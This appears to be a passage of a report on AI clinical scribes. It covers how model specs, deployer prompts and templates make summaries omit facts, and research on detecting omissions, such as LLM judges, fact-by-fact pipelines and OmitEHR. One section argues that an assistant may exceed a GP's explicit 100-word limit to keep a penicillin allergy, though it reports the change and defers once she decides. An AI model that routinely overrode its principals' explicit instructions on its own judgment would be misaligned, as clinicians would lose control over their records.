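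On the day of the Spec revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 more concise for people using ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans or without signing in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. Someone who pastes a ChatGPT summary into a file may therefore get a shorter record because of their plan. A hospital that relied on a model's default length could see its notes change without anyone there altering a setting.

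Other developers have also written rules. Anthropic's short-lived 100-word instruction was a standing prompt for one product, Claude Code. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

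### Templates and prompts

Deployers, the businesses that build products on a model, make more specific choices than developers do. OpenAI's models follow the deployer's instructions over the user's when the two conflict, so a clinician who asks for a fuller note may not get one if the product's prompt sets a length limit.

A template can exclude a fact by having no heading for it. Suppose an orthopaedic clinic's template has headings only for the joint, the scan and the plan. If a patient with a painful knee also mentions breathlessness, the model has to put the breathlessness in the wrong section or leave it out.

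Prompts can exclude facts too. In the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, the vendor told its model to leave out routine details. Whoever writes such a prompt influences every summary before any clinician sees a draft.

Clinicians who review the drafts may never see the prompt. They could check the drafts more effectively if the deployer gave them a short list of what it tells the scribe to leave out. A doctor who knew that the scribe drops stable chronic conditions would at least know to check whether the draft mentions the patient's diabetes.

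One deployer's choice can now apply across a large area. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England Midlands picked Heidi Healthcare as its sole supplier of AI documentation software. With one supplier, a bad default could cause the same omission in thousands of notes, though correcting it would prevent that omission in all later notes. Clinicians would also have fewer chances to compare products, which often miss different facts.

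OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude partly because it trusts that those that restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That argument works better for chatbots than for AI scribes. A clinician who dislikes her scribe can ask the hospital to replace it, but the patient and the doctor at the next hospital aren't the vendor's customers. If clinicians complain about long notes and nobody notices the omissions, competition will favour the scribe that cuts more.

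### What professions and regulators require

Professional and legal rules mostly concern the person who signs a record and the parts it must include. NHS England's guidance, the Joint Commission's rule on discharge summaries and California's law on police reports don't specify how much an AI-written record may omit.

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that 27 AI scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. Device regulation generally requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe for their stated purpose. If UK regulators applied it to scribes, vendors would have to produce more evidence, but somebody would still need to define what counts as a harmful omission.

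A regulator could name facts that a scribe must never omit, as the PRSB does by making some sections mandatory, and test products on consultations that contain those facts. This would be a more useful standard than a maximum error rate, which a vendor could pass or fail depending on how strictly it counted errors.

There is also little evidence on which to base a numerical limit. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page about a programme that helps NHS organisations buy, introduce and evaluate scribes, says the technology's impact on cost and safety is still not well understood (updated November 2026).

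### A 100-word limit and an allergy

The hardest conflicts arise when following an instruction could harm a reader or a patient. Suppose a GP tells her assistant to keep every note under 100 words. She sees an older man who has a cough and worsening kidney function and takes nine medicines, and he mentions that penicillin once made his face swell. The draft note is 98 words without the allergy, and adding "Penicillin allergy: facial swelling" brings it to 102.

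The assistant should first look for three other words to cut. Most drafts have some to spare, so it can usually meet the GP's word limit and still mention the allergy. But suppose this draft has already been trimmed, and every remaining word concerns a dose, a test result or a warning.

The best argument for simply obeying the GP's length limit is that she may know something the assistant doesn't. The allergy may already appear at the top of every screen, or the practice's software may cut off longer notes. She also signs the note. If the assistant broke her limit whenever it thought a fact was important, she couldn't rely on the limit. Models' choices about what to keep also often differ from experts' ratings of importance.

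However, she set the limit before the patient mentioned the allergy, so she never decided to leave it out. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that in situations the instructions don't cover, a model should use sound judgment and still do what people intended. This is one of those situations, because the GP asked for a short note without saying to omit allergies. Under the 2025 Spec, her instruction would override the guideline on length but not the honesty rule, which only an explicit instruction can override.

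The assistant could return the 98-word note with a separate message saying that it left out a penicillin allergy to meet the limit and asking whether to add it. The GP would still make the decision, and she would have the information she needs. This is close to the position Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI, that a model should warn people about a bad decision but let them make it.

The GP may not read the flag. In the invented figures used earlier, recording the allergy was worth 150 minutes. If she acts on nine flags in ten, relying on a flag loses an average of 15 minutes compared with putting the allergy in the note. Putting it in the note adds four words, which take about a second to read, or 20 seconds over 20 readings. She will also pay less attention to flags if every note comes with one.

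Exceeding the limit gives her the same choice with a safer default. The assistant includes the allergy and tells her the note is now 102 words long. She can delete four words if she disagrees, but the allergy stays in the record if she never reads the message.

One objection is that 102 words could easily become 140, because a model can justify keeping almost anything. The deployer can prevent this by letting the note exceed the limit only for a short list of facts, such as allergies, dangerous drug interactions and urgent follow-up. Software with a fixed limit might also cut off the end of the note, which could be the plan. In that case the assistant should keep the note under the limit, and the software shouldn't let the GP sign until she has answered the flag.

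The assistant could also refuse to write the note. The GP couldn't overlook a refusal, and a dangerous record is arguably worse than none. For questions involving confidential information, the 2025 Spec ranked refusing to answer above a lie of omission. But a GP who gets no draft will write the note herself, perhaps at the end of the day, and may forget the allergy too. Refusing makes more sense if she tells the assistant to write "no known allergies", because that statement is false and a later doctor could act on it.

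The assistant should probably exceed an ordinary length limit by a few words and say so. If the GP replies that the allergy is already in its own field and she wants it out of the note, the assistant should remove it, since she has now made a decision about the allergy itself. If she gives no reason, the case is harder, because leaving the final decision to her respects her judgment but the patient isn't there to object.

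The hospital or practice can settle most of this in advance. A deployer's instructions outrank a user's, so the prompt can require notes to include allergies whatever length the user requests. The GP can still edit the draft, but she would have to delete the allergy deliberately.

### Who should decide, and who is liable?

Professional standards are the best basis for deciding what a record must always contain. Professions write them partly for readers who weren't present, and the same standard can apply to every vendor's product. But they tend to be vague about everything else, slow to change, and absent where no profession exists, as with an agent's report on its own work.

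A professional standard puts most of the legal risk on the person who signs the document. Courts commonly judge doctors against accepted professional practice, so a patient harmed because a note omitted an allergy would have a stronger case if the standard clearly required notes to include allergies. A clear list of required items could also protect a doctor who left out something else, and so give her less reason to pad the note.

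Local configuration works well for choices that depend on the readers and their software. A hospital knows whether its allergy field appears on every screen, which other hospitals receive its letters, and whether those hospitals can open its files. A developer usually knows none of this. But a hospital gets most of its feedback from its own staff rather than from readers elsewhere.

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a hospital may have to pay for a doctor's mistake. The hospital might itself be at fault if it chose a template with nowhere to record allergies. In a small practice, the GP who chose the template may also sign the note, so the distinction between the employer's fault and the doctor's matters less.

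A developer's default is most useful where nobody else has set a rule. An agent that updates a sales report should mention a missing file even if neither the user nor her employer asked for this. Deployers can also use the default as a starting point. OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so a council could adapt the spec's rule against misleading third parties for its social care summaries, even if it uses another company's model.

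Patients may find it hard to hold the developer liable. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering businesses healthcare configurations of its models for finding, comparing and summarizing medical evidence, and it states that they do not replace professional medical judgment. If a hospital has also overridden the default length, the developer can argue that the hospital caused the omission. The outcome would vary between countries, and contracts between developers, vendors and hospitals can change who eventually pays.

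The most workable arrangement is for professions to list the facts that must be included whatever the length limit, for deployers to put that list in their prompts and decide what else to include, and for developers to train models to report what they cut. The people who sign the documents would still carry much of the liability for choices they didn't make. Hospitals could make this less unfair by telling clinicians what the prompt excludes and requiring vendors to announce any change that affects the length of notes.

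## Can a signer or an automatic check catch what is missing?

The person who signs a record is responsible for what it leaves out, but can only fill the gaps they notice. Biro and colleagues, who tested the two scribes that made mostly omissions, also studied how well doctors review AI drafts. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before "sending" the replies, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

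In a study of 20 physicians, between 13 and 15 failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to epocrates. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

The study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians could also see the patient's question, which gives some idea of what a reply should cover, while a signer reading a consultation note has no such prompt.

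Clinicians find more when they have the source and are looking for gaps. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with their sources, highlight important omissions, and edit the summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions that a language model had identified, and spent 11.4 minutes on each review. Some of the documents covered whole hospital stays, which take longer to check than a consultation, but few GPs could spend close to 11 minutes on each note.

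Reviewers also differ a lot in how much they catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the missing words in radiology reports, 61.8% on average. Those gaps were detectable from the report itself, so they were easier to find than a missing fact that leaves no trace.

### Editing and over-trust

Clinicians often heavily edit AI drafts, but this doesn't mean they have checked them for gaps. Most of the evidence comes from replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received. Dartmouth's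 *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

A doctor can soften the tone of a draft, correct a dose and cut a paragraph without checking whether the draft leaves out something the patient said. The emergency clinicians who mostly added text to their AI drafts clearly noticed some gaps, but their edits don't show how many they missed.

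Over-trust could explain some of the missed errors. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", and a fluent draft may look more finished than it is. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment all worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from the results how much was due to over-trust and how much to haste. Someone writing a reply from scratch in the same few minutes might have left out the same things.

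### Notes with one known gap

An LLM judge can read every transcript in full, which a busy signer can't. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes to test whether LLM judges detect missing facts. Each pair consists of a complete note and a copy with one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

The researchers needed complete notes to start from, but the clinicians' notes they audited contained an average of 7 to 11 material discrepancies with the transcript. So a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The researchers used this list to repair the notes, then removed facts from them one at a time.

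Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

Each judge scored both notes in a pair. If *s* is the score, the judge's discrimination is

$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{complete}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{complete}})$$

A judge that always gives the flawed note a lower score gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

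Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model without extended reasoning. The versions differed in whether they checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they were asked once or eight times. Their discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

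A hospital would do worse than these figures suggest, because it has no complete copy of each note for comparison. Two of the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

A Gemini model was also worse at detecting omissions, with discrimination of 0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for added or altered facts. But it was more useful on single notes. One version flagged about 20% of notes that had an omission and 2% of complete notes, so the choice of model matters.

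### Why rewording and voting did not help

Asking the judge to check completeness raised its discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.05. Using scores instead of yes-or-no answers added about as much, and asking eight times added 0.04. Repeated votes reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they can't help much if the judge misses the same gap every time.

Changing the wording of the prompt had a limited effect. A judge that Composo uses in its own evaluations, whose prompt included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors", flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the figure fell to 13.1%. When they told the judge to report significant omissions, it rose to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

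Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, software that repeatedly analyses a prompt's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. Some rewritten prompts scored better during this process, but not on new consultations.

Language models have similar trouble with a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions together and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on the F1 score, which falls when a model fails to list a missing line or lists one that isn't missing.

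The researchers then inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code instead of deleting lines. Three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code at finding these insertions. They scored about 57 points lower, on average, at finding deletions. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line, but it would be no use for a consultation note, which rewords nearly everything in the transcript.

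Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on the text it is given. As the model processes each token, it compares a "query" with a "key" for each earlier token and draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match. A deleted line has no tokens, and so no keys to match. To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%.

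That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since markers would make the task easier even if the explanation were wrong. A judge checking a real note can't use markers, because whoever placed them would already need to know where the gaps were. *AbsenceBench* tested only models from early 2025 or before, and current models may do much better on poems, but Fox and colleagues' more recent results suggest that the difficulty persists in clinical notes.

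### Checking one fact at a time

A judge does better when it has specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of smaller ones:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
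4. The system flags the note if any fact graded "critical" is absent.

For the patient with the painful knee, the list should include breathlessness on the stairs. The signer would see a flag naming the missing symptom if the model graded it "critical", but not if it graded it "supporting". When Fox and colleagues also flagged missing supporting facts, the check caught 59.0% of notes with an omission but flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes leave out many such facts.

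GEPA had independently produced a similar method. One of its prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one in a single response. The prompt did poorly when the model was not given room to reason. When the model could reason at length, it gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

| Method | Discrimination, omissions | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
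|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline costs about 45 cents a note and the single prompt about 5 cents. But the single prompt gives the signer only a score, so she has to reread the note against the transcript. The pipeline identifies specific omissions, such as an unrecorded allergy to clindamycin, which she can check in seconds. It needs a separate check for false statements, such as an invented examination, because it only looks for listed facts that are missing from the note.

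The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. The ordinary judge reached 0.67 when it could reason at length without the list.

Averaging the verdicts also makes them much less useful. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts covered by less than three percentage points, and that share varies by more than this among complete notes. In one comparison with a 2.1% false alarm rate, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

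The test may favour the pipeline, which lists facts from the transcript much as the researchers did to build the benchmark. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did about as well on the same pairs (0.80). A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician was a co-author, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes.

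### Results on real scribe notes

The benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to the real notes from the researchers' census of commercial scribes. The researchers tested 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had verified no errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

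Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Real notes lack more facts than the benchmark notes, which each have only one deliberate gap, and the census's strict panel rejected many possible omissions that a doctor might want fixed. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them the missing fact it named appeared to match the verified one.

With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes and 154 of them contain an omission, the rate in the census. The check would flag about 50 of those 154 and about 44 of the other 846. A signer would have good reason to read flagged notes carefully but little reason to assume that unflagged notes are complete.

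A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes, because at the original threshold the single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

### Deciding which gaps to show the signer

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, also lists facts from a conversation and checks which ones a summary lacks. It uses GPT-4 to propose up to ten possible diagnoses and judge how each fact bears on them. A missing fact counts for more if it is the only evidence of its kind for or against a diagnosis. In one summary of a tired, dizzy patient, a missing low haemoglobin result received the highest weight and a trip to Vermont one of the lowest, though *MED-OMIT* notes that the trip could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. Three doctors agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of judgments about whether a fact was missing and 89.3%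 of those about importance, but they saw some of its answers before giving their own. The method is best suited to facts that help with diagnosis, so a patient's worry about living alone might score low even if a social worker needs to know about it.

Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, scores each source sentence for how important it is and how likely the summary is to lack it, then flags those that score above a set threshold on both. The researchers set the two thresholds together, using documents with known omissions, so that the flags should miss no more than a chosen share of omissions on average. In the main experiments that share was 15%, with 95% confidence. When they set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the flags missed between 19% and 50%. The guarantee applies only to documents like the ones used to set the thresholds, and GPT-5 decided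 what counted as an omission. CARE flagged 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, but for one group of discharge summaries it flagged about 236 of the 359 sentences in the average set of hospital notes, so many that a signer might as well read the whole chart.

The three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' trial did some of their 75 reviews with CARE's flags. In those reviews, either CARE or the clinician caught 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% caught by clinicians without the flags. Reviews with the flags took no longer.

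It is less clear that the flags improved the summaries. Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions with flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could have been chance. In a model's comparison of the summaries before and after editing, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags. A hospital testing such a system should therefore measure what ends up in the signed record as well as what the software flags.

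### Learning what matters from past summaries

MED-OMIT and CARE both ask a language model which facts are important. Lin and colleagues' system, OmitEHR, instead learns from what clinicians put in earlier summaries. It works in four steps:

1. **Labelling.** GPT-5-mini marks each sentence in a past admission's notes as salient if the clinician's hospital course states it or reflects it indirectly.
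2. **Training.** A smaller model learns to predict these labels from a sentence's wording and context, such as the type of note it is in, how often it recurs and how close it is to discharge.
3. **Ranking.** For a new admission, the trained model ranks the source sentences by salience and keeps the top 100.
4. **Checking.** A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and the system flags those it doesn't cover.

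The expensive model therefore checks at most 100 sentences, however long the hospital stay. Screening a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Using a language model to judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with such a pipeline on AI-written summaries of 25 admissions. Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten highest-ranked candidates per summary without knowing which system had produced them.

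| Result | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR did better by both standards, although the clinicians often disagreed about what counted as an omission. The system it was compared with used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The two systems did about equally well on their top-ranked candidate, so OmitEHR's advantage came from lower-ranked candidates.

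The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate, which may have made some seem more important. Lin and colleagues also didn't include any sentences that the summary already covered or that were plainly unimportant, so the results can't show how readily the clinicians would have accepted a false alarm.

The test measured how many of the flagged omissions were genuine, not how many omissions the system missed. It could have missed many, because it checked only the 100 top-ranked sentences from each admission. On average, those included only 52% of the admission's salient sentences, partly because an average admission had about 220 of them.

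### Does it learn clinicians' omissions too?

OmitEHR can't distinguish facts that past clinicians left out as unimportant from facts they forgot. An obvious risk is that it will miss the absence of reasons for medication changes, since even good discharge letters usually lack them.

Training a model on thousands of summaries protects it against occasional mistakes. If one tired doctor leaves out a blood clot that nearly every other doctor would include, the model should still learn that blood clots matter. But it also learns the omissions that many doctors share, whether they come from habit, old billing rules or a template without the right heading.

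The clinicians judged only what the systems had flagged, so their review can't show how serious this is. They would not have been shown a sentence that OmitEHR had learned not to flag. They may also share the habits of the doctors whose summaries were used to train it.

A hospital could reduce the problem by adding certain facts to the check regardless of their rank, such as allergies, medication changes and the reasons for them, and pending test results. It could take the list from a professional standard or from the GPs who receive the summaries. The check would still miss an unusual fact that nobody thought to list.

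### What remains undetected

The methods in Fox and colleagues' benchmark were worst at noticing that a fact was missing from its proper place when the note restated it elsewhere, such as an examination finding that appears only in the doctor's impression. Of the 293 omissions in the main results, 57 were of this kind. The fact-by-fact pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate of 6.2%, though it flagged 53.3% of the notes that left a fact out completely.

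The checker accepts a mention anywhere in the note, so it finds the second one and marks the fact as present. That may be right for a doctor who reads the whole note. But in 55 of 61 such cases in the full benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where software that copies only one section into a referral could miss it.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. The method would require knowing which section each fact belongs in, and it might lead scribes to repeat facts under several headings, which would make notes longer.

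The pipeline can also miss facts that matter only in combination, because it grades each fact separately. All these systems can only compare the record with its source, so they can't catch an examination finding that nobody said aloud. The signer has to notice that omission herself while she still remembers the examination.

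## How can brevity and completeness be scored together?

A hospital may know which facts two scribes miss and still find it hard to choose between them if one writes fuller notes and the other writes notes that are easier to read. Someone has to decide how many extra words are acceptable to include another fact. Most scoring methods include an unstated assumption about this, and different methods can rank the same two notes in opposite orders.

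### Rating scales

Many of the scribe comparisons use PDQI-9, a questionnaire in which raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, including thoroughness, succinctness, accuracy, organisation and usefulness. The scores add up to a total between 9 and 45.

Adding the two scores gives a point of thoroughness the same weight as a point of succinctness. A note that scores 5 for thoroughness and 2 for succinctness totals 7, the same as a note that scores 2 and 5. But a coroner would probably prefer the thorough note, while a doctor between appointments would probably prefer the succinct one.

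Adding up the scores also hides the trade-off, as it did in the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, which used a ten-item version, AI notes scored highest for succinctness (3.9 out of 5) and lowest for thoroughness (3.4), but the total of 36.2 out of 50 shows neither. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* reports that the AI narratives in the San Francisco comparison were more concise and less comprehensive than the physicians', with no difference in overall quality. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* introduced a new rating instrument in October 2026 and calls its total a "pragmatic summary indicator", not a measure of one underlying quality. Anyone who publishes a total should also publish the separate scores.

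Raters also have to agree for the scores to mean much. In the original test of the questionnaire, *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, accepted for publication in 2012, they did. Physicians rated admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries with a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. (The study also concluded that users would need separate tools to measure redundancy, so the succinctness item was never meant to do that job alone.)

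Fox and colleagues cite a study from an emergency department where raters agreed far less. Two people rated each of 220 notes, and the correlation between their totals was 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's. One note got 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. Raters agreed on whether a note had left anything out only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

The emergency raters had no training with the questionnaire and spent two to four minutes on each note. The physicians who helped develop the questionnaire took seven to ten minutes and could see the patient's whole history. Some of the disagreement may also have been legitimate, because many pairs combined a doctor with a nurse, who may need different things from a note.

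Doctors rating AI summaries have also had trouble agreeing. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, residents rated summaries of 31 phone calls about heart attack patients on eight of the PDQI qualities. Their scores matched exactly 62% of the time, but the average kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.19. Kappa can be low despite frequent matches when most scores are similar, because two raters who both usually give a 4 will often match by chance.

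PDSQI-9, a successor to PDQI-9 designed for AI summaries of a patient's notes, keeps thoroughness and succinctness as separate items. Its developers reported a reliability of about 0.87. That is much higher than the emergency result but close to PDQI-9's result in its first test, so a hospital should check that its own raters agree before relying on either tool.

Even trained raters can't judge a note's accuracy without the source. One emergency rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy because they hadn't been at the consultations and couldn't judge.

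### Two notes from one consultation

Counting facts avoids some of these problems. Suppose a consultation contains 5 critical facts, 10 supporting facts and 10 peripheral ones. The scorer gives 10 points for each critical fact in the note, 3 for each supporting fact and 1 for each peripheral fact, so a note with everything gets 90. The note's weighted coverage is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

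where *w*ᵢ is the weight of fact *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the note states it and 0 if not. The figures below are invented.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 words | 300 words |
| Critical facts (of 5) | 5 | 4 |
| Supporting facts (of 10) | 4 | 10 |
| Peripheral facts (of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Points (of 90) | 62 | 79 |
| Weighted coverage | 69% | 88% |
| Points per 100 words | 52 | 26 |
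| Any critical fact missing? | No | Yes |

B scores higher on coverage because it loses 10 points for the missing critical fact but gains 27 from its extra supporting and peripheral facts. Few doctors would accept that exchange if the missing fact were a penicillin allergy. A would win only if each critical fact were worth more than 27 points.

A wins easily on points per word, but points per word is a bad rule because it favours tiny notes. A note containing only "Allergic to penicillin" would score 10 points for three words, more than six times A's rate.

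A rule that fails any note with a critical omission also favours A. But on its own, it would give the same pass to a note that listed only the five critical facts, so the scorer still needs a way to rank passing notes.

One option is to charge for length directly:

$$N = \sum_i w_i x_i - \lambda n$$

Here *n* is the number of words and λ is the number of points deducted per word. If one point is deducted for every 10 words, A scores 50 and B scores 49. If one point is deducted for every 12 words, A scores 52 and B scores 54. A small change in λ reverses the ranking, but the deduction is at least explicit, so people can debate it. A hospital could also express the weights in minutes of readers' time, as in the expected-cost rule, and deduct the time it takes to read each word.

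The hospital should look at the missing facts as well as the score, whichever rule it uses. Adding those three words about penicillin to B would raise its score to 89 points and remove its only critical omission. That would probably help more than switching to the scribe that wrote A.

### Who decides which facts are critical?

The comparison depends on the grades, and graders often disagree. The two models that Fox and colleagues tested without a written rubric barely agreed on importance (a kappa of 0.18), while a different pair that used a rubric reached 0.66. The rubric also changed the grades themselves. When models from one family graded with and without it, agreement between the two sets of grades was only 0.39.

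Even with the rubric, the graders differed on 93 of 613 facts, or about 15%, and the benchmark uses the lower grade when they differ. If they had differed on the fact B left out, that fact would count as supporting instead of critical, and the maximum would fall to 83 points. B would no longer fail for a critical omission, and it would clearly beat A on coverage, with 79 points to A's 55.

If the graders had an independent 15% chance of disagreeing about each of five critical facts, they would disagree about at least one of them in 56% of consultations.

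Using the same rubric, a physician author and an independent clinician matched its existing grades on 25 of 32 items across two sittings and were never more than one grade away. That agreement is good enough for an average over many notes. But critical and supporting are only one grade apart, so these disagreements affect a pass-or-fail rule much more than an average.

Different readers may also deserve different weights. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026), paediatric cardiologists and parents rated AI summaries of 50 children's intensive care notes. The parents rated the summaries' helpfulness between 3.25 and 3.36 out of 4, while the doctors, guessing how helpful a family would find them, gave 2.97. Some summaries that doctors thought unhelpful were very helpful to parents. However, the parents were reading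 about other people's children, and might have wanted more or less detail about their own.

Researchers often score an AI's note by comparing it with one that a clinician wrote, using public collections that pair consultations with clinicians' notes. A scorer could try to avoid choosing weights this way, but these clinicians' notes are a poor standard, because all 98 that Fox and colleagues audited differed materially from their transcripts.

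In clinicians' notes of UK consultations, 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. Others turned doubt into certainty, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A scorer who treated the clinician's note as correct could mark down an AI note for keeping the doubt. The scorer would also give no credit for a fact the clinician had forgotten, and might think the AI note too long for including it.

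The audit graded 345 of the 1,030 UK discrepancies as critical, too many to dismiss as reasonable brevity.

A list of facts taken from the transcript is a better standard. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. It also found facts they had not listed. Someone then has to trim the list, because every unimportant fact on it lowers a short note's coverage. Deciding how much each fact matters is harder than finding the facts.

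### Predicting a diagnosis from a shorter note

A functional test avoids grading facts by using the shorter text for some task and measuring how well that goes. Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, used the diagnosis of heart failure. They took 64,734 hospital notes, kept only the sections a doctor would have at admission, and generated over 192,000 summaries of three kinds:

- **One-step:** a model summarised the whole note at once.
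- **Structured:** a model separately summarised the main complaint, medical history, examination, and social and family background.
- **Distilled:** a model condensed the structured summary further.

They then trained three language models to predict heart failure from the full notes or from one kind of summary. The table gives averages across the three models.

| Text | Average words | Reduction | AUROC | AUPRC |
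|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| One-step | 262 | 36% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Structured | 195 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Distilled | 87 | 79% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with heart failure than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC also depends on what share of the patients the model flags have heart failure. Guessing would score an AUPRC of about 0.22 here, because 22% of the patients had heart failure.

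The summaries kept most of the information that the models needed, but the models still made noticeably more errors with them. On average, they ranked a pair of patients in the wrong order about 6% of the time with full notes and 10% with distilled summaries. The paper describes the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but by its own word counts the notes were less than five times as long.

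Most of the drop from structured to distilled summaries came from one model, Phi-4, whose AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.873. AUROC for the other two models fell by only 0.005 each. How much a writer can shorten a note therefore depends partly on which person or model will read it.

People and an LLM judge also assessed the study's summaries, and which length did best depended on the measure. The judge rated the distilled summaries most factually reliable. Two clinicians preferred the one-step summaries to the distilled ones in 9 of 12 comparisons, for both relevance and usefulness in making decisions. They said the distilled summaries were short but sufficient for clear cases.

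Prediction accuracy misses a lot that matters in a record. Heart failure leaves many traces in a note, such as breathlessness, swollen ankles and the drugs a patient takes, so a model can still predict it when a summary omits one of them. A penicillin allergy may appear only once and is unrelated to heart failure, so a summariser could leave out every allergy without lowering its score.

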